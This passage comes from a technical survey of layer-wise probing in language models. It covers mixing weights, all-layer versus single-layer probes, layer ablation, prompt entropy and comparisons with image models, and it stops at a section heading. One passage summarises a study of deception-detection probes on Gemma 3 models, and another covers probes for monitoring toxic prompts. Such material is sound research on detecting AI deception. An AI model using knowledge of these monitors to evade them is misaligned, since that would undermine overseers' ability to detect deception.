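During training, probe accuracy at each layer changes differently for different properties. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tests whether a probe can identify the language of a text from each layer of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. Accuracy was similarly high in all layers between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then fell in the middle layers but stayed high in the last ones. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes on OLMo-2-7B recovered a word's dictionary form more accurately early in training than at the end. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on dictionary forms fell with both layer depth and training, while accuracy on inflection, such as tense or number, remained high.

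In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B. One task was to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", where a single word gives the answer. Average accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat. Because so many layers were nearly equally accurate, a probe over all of them could distribute its weights in many ways with little effect on accuracy.

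In a harder task, the answer depended on context, such as whether someone lied to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Once probes could solve it early in training, the best layer settled between layers 8 and 10 and stayed there. BERT's layer weights, by contrast, separated over a long period. The results come from different models, tasks and measures, so they do not contradict each other.

The layers' parameters also change in the same early period. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the size of the attention matrices in a 12-layer model. The sizes were nearly identical across layers before step 4,000 and began to diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000. This is compatible with layers taking on different roles, but the paper measured the model's own weights, not a probe's.

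After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, for example to follow instructions. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for authorship before and after this post-training. At the tokens of the text itself, probes transferred between the two versions with little loss at any depth. At the last position, retrained probes did worse after post-training in the upper third of the layers in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts. A profile from a base model may therefore carry over to its post-trained version at some token positions but not others.

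### Layer scale changes during training too

Layer weights can also shift during training because the size of the activations changes, since mixing weights compensate for differences in norm. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues averaged the raw hidden states, so this could affect their results. The risk is smaller for BERT than for most models because BERT normalises the output of each layer. All 13 hidden states should therefore have about the same norm at step 0, and Fayyaz and colleagues found similar norms across the layers of a fully trained BERT, but the norms could still diverge during training.

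Differences in activation size between layers are more likely to distort comparisons in next-token models. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the typical activation is about eight times larger in the late layers than in the early ones. This distorted a measure called fragility, the amount of random noise that makes a probe's accuracy collapse. Late layers appeared to tolerate up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones at step 10,000. With activations rescaled to the same size in every layer, the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training.

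Rescaling also removed the apparent trend over training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average noise that probes tolerated fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units, but it hardly changed after rescaling, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The drop in raw units must therefore be mostly due to shrinking activations.

One cause of such shrinking is weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls a model's parameters towards zero. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tests this by continuing a run from a checkpoint near the peak of its activation scale. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate decayed as usual.

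Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models over 143,000 training steps. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined, while in the middle layers it kept growing until the end. If researchers repeated the BERT experiment on Pythia with raw hidden states, the centre of gravity could therefore move even if the information in each layer stayed the same. Rescaling every layer again at each checkpoint, leaving out the first token, would remove most of that effect.

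## Probes across all layers of recent large language models

In BERT, the mixing weights came out nearly equal for many tasks. This could mean that the information was evenly spread across layers, or that nothing in training pushed the probe to favor one layer. Kyriakou and colleagues helped separate these possibilities with an experiment on two recent next-token models. They trained probes with mixing weights over all layers, removed layers from the trained probes to see how performance changed, and repeated the test with every weight fixed at the same value.

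### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, answered short factual questions in six languages. The questions came from MKQA (up to 5,237 per language) and Global-MMLU (4,215 per language). GPT-4.1 models marked each answer right or wrong, and agreed with human annotators on 90.3% of a sample. Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe to predict that mark from the hidden states of the model that gave the answer. In the main experiments, they trained it only on French and tested it on all six languages.

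The probe reads one token, either the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer, or the last token of the answer. It averages the layers using mixing weights and then applies a single linear layer with 4,096 weights, so it is strictly a linear probe.

The setup rules out two causes of flat or distorted weights that complicated the BERT studies. The probe averages standardised hidden states, so a layer cannot gain weight merely by having a small norm. The L2 penalty applies to the 4,096 classifier weights but not to the mixing weights, so it does not pull the mixing weights towards equality.

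Kyriakou and colleagues also trained for much longer, settling on 60 to 210 passes through the data in batches of four examples. That is roughly 43,000 to 190,000 steps, while the morphology probes on BERT typically stopped after about 350 steps. The mixing weights again started out equal, but they had ample time to change.

### The learned weights

At the last answer token, weight shifted from early layers to middle layers on both datasets, while the weights at the last question token stayed closer to uniform. Predictions were also better at the answer token. On French MKQA questions, Qwen3's probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 at the answer token and 0.73 at the question token. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

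Kyriakou and colleagues checked how stable the profiles are by retraining the probe with each of the six languages as the source and with different random seeds. The variation in weights across languages was 0.49 to 0.84 times the variation across seeds. They take this as evidence that the layer profile is largely independent of the source language. The ranking of layers by weight was also similar across source languages, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.69, although the least similar pair of languages had a correlation of only 0.25.

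The ratio is a weaker result than it seems because layer weights vary a lot across seeds. For Llama on MKQA, the standard deviation of a layer's weight across seeds was 0.0118, or 38% of the 0.031 that each of the 32 layers would get if weighted equally. For Qwen3 on Global-MMLU, it was 44% of an equal share. A single training run is therefore a poor guide to the weight of any one layer, and only broad differences, such as those between early and middle layers, are reliable. If the comparison between languages used profiles averaged over ten seeds, noise alone would produce a ratio of about 0.32, so the languages may well differ by more than chance.

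### Removing three layers at a time

The probe's output before the final sigmoid is

$$z = b + \sum_\ell s_\ell\,(v \cdot h_\ell)$$

where $v$ holds the classifier weights and $b$ is an offset. Each layer therefore contributes its own score, $v \cdot h_\ell$, multiplied by its mixing weight. Kyriakou and colleagues intervened on this sum in two ways, without retraining the probe. Weight ablation sets the mixing weights of some layers to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Representation ablation keeps the weights but replaces the scores of the chosen layers with scores from other test questions. The shuffled scores have the same distribution as before but no connection to the answer at hand.

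Kyriakou and colleagues removed three neighbouring layers at a time, because the next layer can make up for a single missing one. Removing middle layers hurt performance most. Removing late layers sometimes improved predictions for languages the probe had not seen in training, which they attribute to French-specific features in those layers. A probe is well calibrated if answers it scores at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Removing middle layers harmed calibration more in the new languages than in French, but reduced AUROC by similar amounts in both.

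Removing layers with larger weights tended to cause more damage. Some of this correlation is built into the method, which multiplies each layer's score by its weight before summing. Removing a layer with a weight near zero cannot do much damage, however informative the layer is.

### Equal weights give the same result

To test whether the learned weights mattered, Kyriakou and colleagues fixed all mixing weights at $1/L$ and trained only the linear layer. This uniform probe performed about as well as the one with learned weights. They call the comparison "overall inconsistent", meaning that neither probe was consistently better.

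They then repeated both ablations on the uniform probe. It depended most on the same layers as the learned probe, and their AUROC profiles had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.92 in all eight configurations. The same held for AUPR, a related measure that puts more emphasis on the correct answers. The effects on calibration were smaller and less concentrated in particular layers.

The uniform probe gives every layer the same weight, so differences in damage between layers must come from the scores $v \cdot h_\ell$. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer structure is a property of the model's hidden states and not of the learned weights. They also warn that the uniform probe's success does not mean the signal is spread evenly over the layers. In their view, it shows only that a probe can recover the signal in more than one way.

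Layers with equal mixing weights can contribute unequally to a probe's output. Suppose three layers have mixing weights of one third each, and their scores vary independently across questions, with standard deviations of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4. The second layer then supplies 83% of the variance of the probe's output, even though the effective number of layers by weight is 3. Standardising each of the 4,096 numbers does not prevent this, because the variance of a layer's score also depends on how those numbers vary together along $v$.

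The high rank correlation is limited evidence because it compares the order of the layers and ignores the size of the effects. Some agreement is also unsurprising, since both probes learn from the same redundant hidden states. Neither ablation retrains the probe or tests a layer on its own, so the results show which hidden states the trained probes rely on but only suggest which layers are most informative.

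### What an average of hidden states contains

Kyriakou and colleagues attribute the success of the uniform probe to the residual stream, which makes neighbouring layers similar, and to the many parameters of the linear layer. The residual sum also allows a more exact account. If we write each hidden state as its running sum of layer outputs $g_k$ and collect the terms, the average becomes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} S_k\, g_k, \qquad S_k = \sum_{\ell=k}^{L} s_\ell$$

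Layer $k$'s own output therefore gets the sum of the mixing weights of layer $k$ and all later layers. With 36 equal weights, this sum is $S_k = (37-k)/36$, which is 1 for layer 1, $19/36 \approx 0.53$ for layer 18 and $1/36 \approx 0.03$ for layer 36. Equal weights on the hidden states thus amount to steadily decreasing weights on the layer outputs, as in the 13-state average for BERT.

Since mixing weights are positive, $S_k$ never increases with depth. A probe of this kind therefore cannot use the output of layer 18 without giving the outputs of layers 1 to 17 at least as much weight. The table shows how similar three different profiles are when we compare the weight they put on each layer's output.

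| Mixing weights over 36 layers | Effective layers | $S_6$ | $S_{12}$ | $S_{18}$ | $S_{24}$ | $S_{30}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all layers | 36 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| All on layer 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on layer 12, half on layer 24 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The effective number of layers ranges from 1 to 36 across the three averages, but each average includes the outputs of layers 6, 12 and 18 with a weight of at least one half. The uniform average scales the output of layer 18 by 0.53, so if that layer adds a useful feature along some direction, the classifier only has to multiply its weight along that direction by 1.9 to compensate. Training can therefore end with very different mixing weights at almost the same loss.

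The correction does no harm only if other layers write little along the same direction. Suppose layer 18 writes the signal and each of the other 35 layers adds independent noise as large as the signal along the same direction. The noise variance is then 17 times the squared signal for a probe on layer 18 alone, 35 times for a probe on layer 36, and 44 times for the uniform average. The uniform average does worst because it gives the outputs of layers 1 to 17 more weight than the signal. Since the uniform probes worked well in practice, this case is probably rare. A classifier with 4,096 weights can usually find directions where the signal is strong and other layers interfere little. Alternatively, several layers may write the signal.

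The formula for $S_k$ is only approximate for these probes, because Kyriakou and colleagues standardise each layer before averaging. This divides an output $g_k$ by a different standard deviation in each hidden state that contains it. Suppose that the standard deviation grows by 10% per layer and that each layer's output is a fixed fraction of the current standard deviation. In the uniform average, layer 18's output then contributes 86% as much as layer 1's, and layer 36's contributes 9% as much. Without standardising, and with outputs of equal size, they contribute 53% and 3% as much. Standardising therefore makes the contributions more even up to the middle of the model, but the last few layers' outputs still contribute little.

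Weight ablation is a mild intervention. Removing layers 17 to 19 from a uniform average over 36 raw hidden states, and rescaling the rest, changes the weight on each layer's output by at most 0.043, and most of what those three hidden states contained is still in the average. Representation ablation is stronger, but it corrupts more than the middle layers' own contributions, because the shuffled hidden state of layer 18 also contains everything that layers 1 to 17 added for a different question. Both tests support the claim that the probe reads best from the middle hidden states, but they do not show that the middle layers compute the signal.

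### Many layers that work equally well

If the residual stream carries a signal through most of the model, single-layer probes should do well at most depths. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case, using single-layer deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers and stayed above 0.996 at every layer beyond 30% of the depth, including the last.

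The best layer was number 8 of 26 in the smallest model, 33 of 34 in the next, 23 of 48 in the third and 27 of 62 in the largest. Many layers score so similarly that their ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place, so the jump from 31% to 97% of the depth between the two smallest models probably means nothing. The success of probes on very early layers is also suspicious, because they might be responding to the system prompt and not to deception. The paper therefore leaves out the first 30% of the layers when it picks the best one.

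*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* interprets the plateau as a signal spread over many layers. This interpretation concerns how informative the layers are. The weights of an all-layer probe would still depend mostly on its penalty, as in the two-layer example.

### Does reading every layer improve accuracy?

The redundancy between layers suggests that a probe on all layers should gain little over a probe on one good layer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared the two kinds of linear probe on six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions with two or four options from three trivia datasets, and the probes had to identify the correct option from the hidden states just before the answer. One probe read a single layer at 80% of the depth, and the other read the concatenated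 hidden states of all layers. Each dataset had only about 470 to 600 training examples, so the all-layer probe had far more weights than training examples.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the six models. $C$ is the inverse strength of the L2 penalty, so a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The single-layer probe used $C = 1$.

| Dataset | One layer | All layers, $C=1$ | All layers, $C=0.1$ | All layers, $C=0.01$ |
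|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 2 options | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| MMLU, 2 options | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| SciQ, 2 options | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA, 4 options | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| MMLU, 4 options | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| SciQ, 4 options | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Using all layers instead of one raises the score by at most 0.8 points and lowers it by at most 1.2. Averaged over the six datasets, the single-layer probe scores 93.4, while the all-layer probe scores 93.2, 93.5 and 93.7 as the penalty gets stronger. When Bakker and Louizos varied the depth of the single-layer probe, the all-layer probe mainly beat those on early layers.

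Part of the small gain may come from the penalty and not from the extra layers. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \cdot \text{loss}$$

If all $L$ layers were identical, an all-layer probe could make the same predictions as a single-layer probe with weights $u$ by using weights $u/L$ on each layer. Its squared weights would add up to $\lVert u \rVert^2 / L$, so the penalty would be $L$ times smaller, which has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by $L$. With 32 identical layers, the three all-layer columns would correspond to single-layer probes with $C$ of 32, 3.2 and 0.32.

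The effect has the same direction in real layers, though they are not copies of each other. At equal $C$, a probe on redundant layers is less regularised than a probe on one of them, and with a few hundred examples it should overfit more. Consistent with this, the all-layer probe falls slightly behind at $C=1$ and recovers as the penalty grows. A fair comparison would tune the penalty separately for each kind of probe.

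Bakker and Louizos also trained linear probes on each example's angles to 300 reference examples, called anchors, instead of on its activations. They computed the angles from the hidden states of one layer or from the concatenated hidden states of all layers. They used anchors so that a probe could be reused on a different language model, but the results within one model separate the benefit of the anchors from the benefit of the extra layers.

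Probes were trained to identify correct answers on one trivia dataset and tested on another, in 12 combinations. Ordinary single-layer probes averaged 82.4 AUROC, anchored single-layer probes 86.1, and anchored all-layer probes 87.0. Anchoring accounted for most of the improvement, and reading every layer added about one point.

Bakker and Louizos concatenate the raw hidden states, so layers with larger activations contribute more to the all-layer angles. A cosine sums products of activations, so a layer whose activations are eight times larger, as the late layers' are in OLMo-2 1B, contributes 64 times as much. If the six models have similar gaps in scale, the all-layer angles mostly reflect the layers with the largest activations.

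### Learned weights for each prompt

The all-layer probes above use one set of layer weights for every input. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the weights depend on the input. They built probes that classify prompts from the hidden states of a model in normal use, for example to detect toxic requests without running a separate safety model. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector $x_\ell$, combines these layer vectors into one, and applies a linear classifier.

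They compared three ways to combine vectors and used the same one for tokens and layers. Pooling takes the mean or the maximum and has nothing to learn. A scoring gate computes a score for each layer and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$s_\ell = \tanh(w \cdot x_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The third option, a small multi-head attention module, also lets the layer vectors exchange information before it combines them. It has about 35 million parameters on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 100,000 for the gate.

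The table gives the probes' results on Llama 3.2 3B. ToxicChat and WildGuardMix contain safe and unsafe prompts and are scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) and Emotion (several emotion classes) are scored by accuracy. The last row is SentriLlama, an earlier method that cuts off the same language model at one selected layer and trains a classifier there. Meyoyan and Del Corro took SentriLlama's results from earlier work.

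| Probe | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 69.2 |
| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 86.0 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| Attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 87.7 |
| SentriLlama (one layer) | – | – | 95.9 | 82.2 |

The gate outperforms pooling in every comparison, by 15 points on Emotion. Meyoyan and Del Corro changed how tokens and layers are handled at the same time, so the gain may come from choosing the right tokens. That would be consistent with the result of Kyriakou and colleagues, who found that equal weights did about as well as learned ones. They read one fixed token, so their weights applied only to layers.

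SentriLlama, which selects one layer, scores slightly higher on SST-2 and on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews (95.8, against 95.2 for attention). Reading all layers scores higher on Emotion, by 2.4 points with the gate and 5.5 with attention. SentriLlama's classifiers also differ in other ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of reading one layer rather than many.

### How flat the gate has to be

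Meyoyan and Del Corro plotted the gate's layer weights on ToxicChat. For toxic prompts that the probe classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. For correctly classified harmless prompts, most of the weight was on layers 27 and 28, with a smaller amount on the embedding. Misclassified prompts had weight profiles like those of the class the probe predicted. On SST-2, most of the weight was on layers 17 to 28 for positive reviews, and on the embedding and the last layer for negative ones.

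They conclude that no single layer dominates and that safety information is distributed over the network. The gate's design guarantees part of this result. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no layer can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. With 29 hidden states, the largest possible share for one layer is 21%. Even at the lowest possible entropy, when six layers score 1 and the other 23 score −1, there are about 18 effective layers. The weights from such a gate would look distributed even if a single layer held all the information.

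The differences between classes are more informative than the overall flatness, because the bound applies equally to both classes. But a high weight on a layer means only that the layer's vector points along $w$, which can happen for several reasons. For example, the embedding may have small activations, which would keep its score close to zero for every prompt. When the scores of the middle layers drop to −1, the embedding would have $e \approx 2.7$ times their weight without carrying any signal about toxicity.

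The resemblance between misclassified prompts and the predicted class is also hard to interpret. The weights determine which layers make up the classifier's input vector, so the profile helps determine the probe's prediction. Prompts with the same predicted label would therefore tend to have similar profiles whether or not the label was correct.

### When extra layers help

Computer vision researchers had already asked when a probe benefits from layers other than the last. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) transferred image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 19 new tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The tasks ranged from recognising pets to judging distances in computer-generated scenes.

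They measured how close each task was to the original training by comparing the accuracy of a linear probe on the network's last hidden layer with that of a network trained from scratch. If the probe does much better, the features learned on ImageNet suit the new task.

Evci and colleagues then concatenated the last hidden layer with one additional layer and trained a linear probe on both. With the best extra layer for each task, accuracy rose by 3.5% on average. This is an upper bound, because they chose the extra layer by its test accuracy. The gain was largest for the tasks least similar to ImageNet, with a Spearman correlation of −0.75 between closeness to ImageNet and gain. On tasks similar to ImageNet, the extra layer brought no improvement because the last layer already contained the most useful features.

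More inputs alone could have raised accuracy, so a control used the same number of features but took the additional ones from the last hidden layer of a second network trained from a different random start. Its accuracy was one percentage point lower than with the best extra layer. Much of the gain from a second set of features therefore doesn't require features from another depth, although using a second network doubles the computation.

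The full Head2Toe method concatenates features from all layers, which can produce more than a million inputs. To select among them, it trains a linear classifier with a group lasso, a penalty on the sum over features of

$$r_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to class $j$. Like an L1 penalty, it favours solutions in which most features have no weight, but it keeps or drops each feature for all classes together. The method then keeps the features with the largest $r_i$ and trains a new classifier on them without a penalty. Evci and colleagues scale each layer to unit norm beforehand, which worked better than normalising every feature separately or not normalising at all.

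With this selection, a probe on the frozen network matched the average accuracy of fine-tuning the whole network, and beat it on the tasks furthest from ImageNet. All-layer probes can therefore be worth the extra effort when the last layers have discarded information the task needs. The trivia results of Bakker and Louizos are consistent with this, because a model needs the same information to pick an answer as a probe needs to identify the correct option, so a late layer should already hold it. Reading all layers beat the one-layer method by the widest margin on emotion. The best single layer may leave out something that task needs, but differences between the classifiers could also explain the gap.

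## Where usable information peaks: next-token models compared with others

In the image classifiers that Evci and colleagues studied, the last hidden layer held the best features for tasks close to the original training. In language models, however, a layer near the middle often scores higher than the last one on common text tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in several kinds of model and attribute part of it to the training objective. They argue that autoregressive models, which learn to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it, compress information in their middle layers. They scored each layer separately, so their results show how informative each layer is, and any conclusion about probe weights is an inference.

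### Scoring each layer on 32 tasks

Skean and colleagues compared Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which predict the next token, with BERT and LLM2Vec. Mamba uses a recurrent update instead of attention. LLM2Vec is a set of Llama 3 variants trained further to turn texts into vectors.

They used each layer's output as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text, and scored it on 32 English tasks from the MTEB benchmark. Ten tasks involve classifying texts, nine rating how similar two sentences are, six clustering texts, four ranking candidate texts by relevance, and three deciding whether two texts match.

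In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Pythia-410M's average score was 52.0 with the best layers and 45.5 with the last. The 8-billion-parameter LLM2Vec scored 66.3 with the best layers and 63.9 with the last. Choosing the best layer by its score guarantees that it does at least as well as the last, so the smallest gains are weak evidence, but this selection is unlikely to explain Pythia-410M's 6.5-point gain over 32 tasks.

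Most of these scores do not come from linear probes. MTEB trains a simple classifier only for the ten classification tasks. For the other 22, it compares the embeddings directly, usually by the angle between them. This can miss information that a linear probe would find. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a linear probe can separate them perfectly by ignoring the first number. The last layer may therefore score low because large, irrelevant components dominate the cosine, and a linear probe might still be able to read the useful information.

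Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining task. For example, "The capital of France is" and "They spent their honeymoon in" could both continue with "Paris", so training to predict the next token can favour similar final states for the two texts, although their topics differ. The smaller gap in LLM2Vec fits this idea, because its further training prepared the last layer to produce embeddings. But LLM2Vec is also about 20 times larger than Pythia-410M, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation.

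### Prompt entropy

To explain the peak in the middle, Skean and colleagues use a quantity called prompt entropy, which measures how widely the tokens of one text spread over the directions of the hidden state. Let the rows of a matrix $Z$ be the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Then

$$S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

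This is the entropy formula for layer shares, applied to directions instead of layers, so $e^{S_1}$ is an effective number of directions. If two token vectors have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the shares are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. Tokens at right angles occupy two effective directions, tokens with $c = 0.8$ have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and occupy about 1.4, and identical tokens occupy one. Low entropy means the layer has compressed the tokens into few directions.

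On Wikipedia text, BERT's prompt entropy stayed high at all depths, while Pythia's dipped in the middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training.

Across the layers of Pythia-410M, prompt entropy had a correlation of −0.77 with the average task score, so more compressed layers tended to score higher. The distance correlation, which also captures curved relationships and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.81. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring layers are similar and any quantity that peaks or dips in the middle of the model will correlate with a score that peaks there. Skean and colleagues computed five other measures, including how sharply the path from one token to the next turns and how stable the embeddings are when the text contains typos. All five had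 correlations with the score between −0.72 and −0.84.

Other results make entropy look like an unreliable guide to accuracy:

- The theorems in *Layer by Layer* link high prompt entropy to embeddings that keep different texts apart, which would suggest a positive correlation.
- Of two LLM2Vec models that developers had adapted for embedding tasks, one had higher prompt entropy than the original Llama 3 and the other had lower.
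- *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, compared entropy with accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, the correlation was −0.43 from the second layer on.

If entropy tracked accuracy well, we could also use it to pick a good layer without labels. Skean and colleagues tried this with three measures. Dataset entropy applies the same formula to the average vectors of many texts, while DiME and InfoNCE compare the embeddings of two corrupted copies of each text. The table shows the average MTEB score for each way of choosing a layer.

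| Layer chosen | Pythia-410M | LLM2Vec-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best by task score (needs labels) | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Last | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| Lowest DiME | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Lowest InfoNCE | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| Lowest dataset entropy | 48.1 | 50.4 |

Choosing the layer with the lowest dataset entropy gains 2.6 points in Pythia but loses 13.5 points in LLM2Vec. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Skean and colleagues recommend the minimum-entropy layer and cite gains of 5–10%, which matches the Pythia result but not the LLM2Vec result.

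*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), by contrast, prefers layers with high matrix entropy in the second half of the model. It looks for layers that help a small draft model guess a large model's next tokens (speculative decoding). In Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy starts high, drops sharply and rises to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it peaks at layer 28. Both choices could be right because drafting tokens and clustering texts are different tasks, but then neither high nor low entropy would identify informative layers in general.

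### How one large token can lower the entropy

The dip may also be partly an effect of scale. The formula adds up squared activations, so a single very long token vector can dominate it. For example, 128 token vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, have the maximum entropy. If the first becomes ten times as long as the others, it accounts for 44% of the total and the entropy falls to 70% of the maximum, although the other 127 have not changed. The charted entropies for Pythia, Mamba and BERT fall mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 of the maximum, so one such token would be enough to produce a dip of the size that Skean and colleagues found.

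Language models do have tokens with very large activations, like the first token in the ungated Qwen model. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues saw the largest activations keep growing relative to the median in Pythia's middle layers, where entropy also fell during training. Skean and colleagues also measured entropy inside each layer and found that it dropped sharply only after the layer's output joined the residual stream, as it would if the stream carried a few very large values from layer to layer. Pythia's entropy dip may come from its first token, but this is an inference. Recomputing the entropy without that token would test it.

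### Seven image models

Skean and colleagues looked for the same patterns in image models, because developers have trained these with a wider range of objectives. They compared seven models with the same 24-layer architecture, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. For every layer, they trained an attention probe to recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs. An attention probe is a classifier that learns how much weight to give each patch.

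| Model | Training task | Most accurate layer | Entropy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Intermediate | Dips |
| AIMv2 | Predict the next patch and the next text token | Last | Dips |
| BEiT | Fill in masked patches | Last | Dips (dataset entropy) |
| MAE | Reconstruct masked patches | Last | Mostly no dip |
| DINOv2 | Match different views of an image | Last | Mostly no dip |
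| CLIP | Match images to captions | Last | Mostly no dip |
| ViT | Predict a label | Last | Mostly no dip |

AIM, which was trained to predict image patches in order, is the only image model that resembles Pythia in both respects. In the other image models, accuracy rose until the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective causes the middle-layer bottleneck, whether the data are text or images.

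### Is autoregressive training the cause?

The main weakness of this argument is the small number of models. Only AIM and AIMv2 are autoregressive, and AIMv2 has no peak in the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that its additional text task changes how it compresses information. That may be true, but then one of the two relevant models needs a separate explanation. If exactly one of the seven models peaked in the middle for reasons unrelated to its objective, there would be a 2/7 (29%) chance that it was AIM or AIMv2.

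Size is unlikely to explain the difference between AIM and the other models, because they share an architecture. Training data could, because the models learned from different collections of images. MAE was trained on ImageNet, which is also the source of the test photographs. ViT was trained to predict labels, a task very close to the probe's, so we can infer little about autoregressive training from the high accuracy of its last layer.

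The models also differ in how closely the training task is tied to the last layer. MAE passes its hidden states to a separate decoder that reconstructs the missing pixels. Researchers discard this decoder before probing, so the last layer they probe never had to produce pixels itself. A model without such a decoder has to prepare its predictions in its final layers, which may displace other information. This difference could make MAE's accuracy keep rising through the last layer even if predicting patches in order had no special effect.

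AIM's and Pythia's peaks were also measured differently. The attention probe used on AIM can learn, separately for each layer, to ignore uninformative patches, while most of the MTEB tasks used on Pythia compare text embeddings without training anything on top of them. Repeating the image comparison with a plain average of the patches instead would show whether the ranking of layers depends on the probe.

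BERT is the strongest evidence against the explanation. It was trained to fill in masked tokens and has no marked entropy dip, yet its intermediate layers also outperform its last one on the MTEB tasks. The masked image models BEiT and MAE have the same broad type of objective but are most accurate at the last layer. Mamba is autoregressive but has a flatter entropy curve than Pythia, according to the paper's discussion of architectures.

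Autoregressive training may contribute to the middle-layer dip in entropy, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a peak in accuracy. A cleaner test would train one architecture on the same images under both objectives, with several random starts for each. The comparisons of BERT with XLNet also lacked multiple random starts.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

The sample of models is larger for text than for images. *Model Internal Sleuthing* covers 25 text models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. It probes one layer at a time, without mixing weights, to predict a word's dictionary form (its lexical identity) and its inflection.

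As in Pythia-6.9B, probes recovered a word's dictionary form best in the early layers and its inflection well throughout the model. The pattern was broadly the same in masked models, such as BERT and DeBERTa, and next-token models, such as Pythia and Llama. How well probes work at each layer therefore seems to depend less on the training objective than on which of these two properties is probed.

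The result for dictionary forms reflects individual words more than grammar. The probes learned random labels about as well as the real dictionary forms, whereas for inflection they did better on the real labels by 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages. There are thousands of dictionary forms, many of them rare, so the probes probably memorise which vector belongs to which word. Memorising is easiest in the early layers, before attention has mixed in much of the context.

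The same paper counts the principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most) needed to account for half of the variance. The table gives the counts for six of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (masked) | 123 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-2 XL | 113 | 1 | 118 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 184 | 1 | 9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 404 | 310 | 41 |
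| Llama-3.1-8B | 373 | 240 | 35 |

Every model here except BERT is a next-token model, but only GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen drop to a single component in the middle layers, while Llama and OLMo-2 keep hundreds. The component count is taken over words from many sentences, so it isn't the same as prompt entropy, but it is further evidence that next-token training doesn't always compress the middle layers. A few extremely large activations could also produce a count of 1.

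Probe accuracy stayed high in the collapsed layers, so heavy compression does not always remove information that a linear probe can use. Most of the variance can lie along a direction that is irrelevant to the label, and the probe can give that direction no weight.

### What this means for the BERT pipeline

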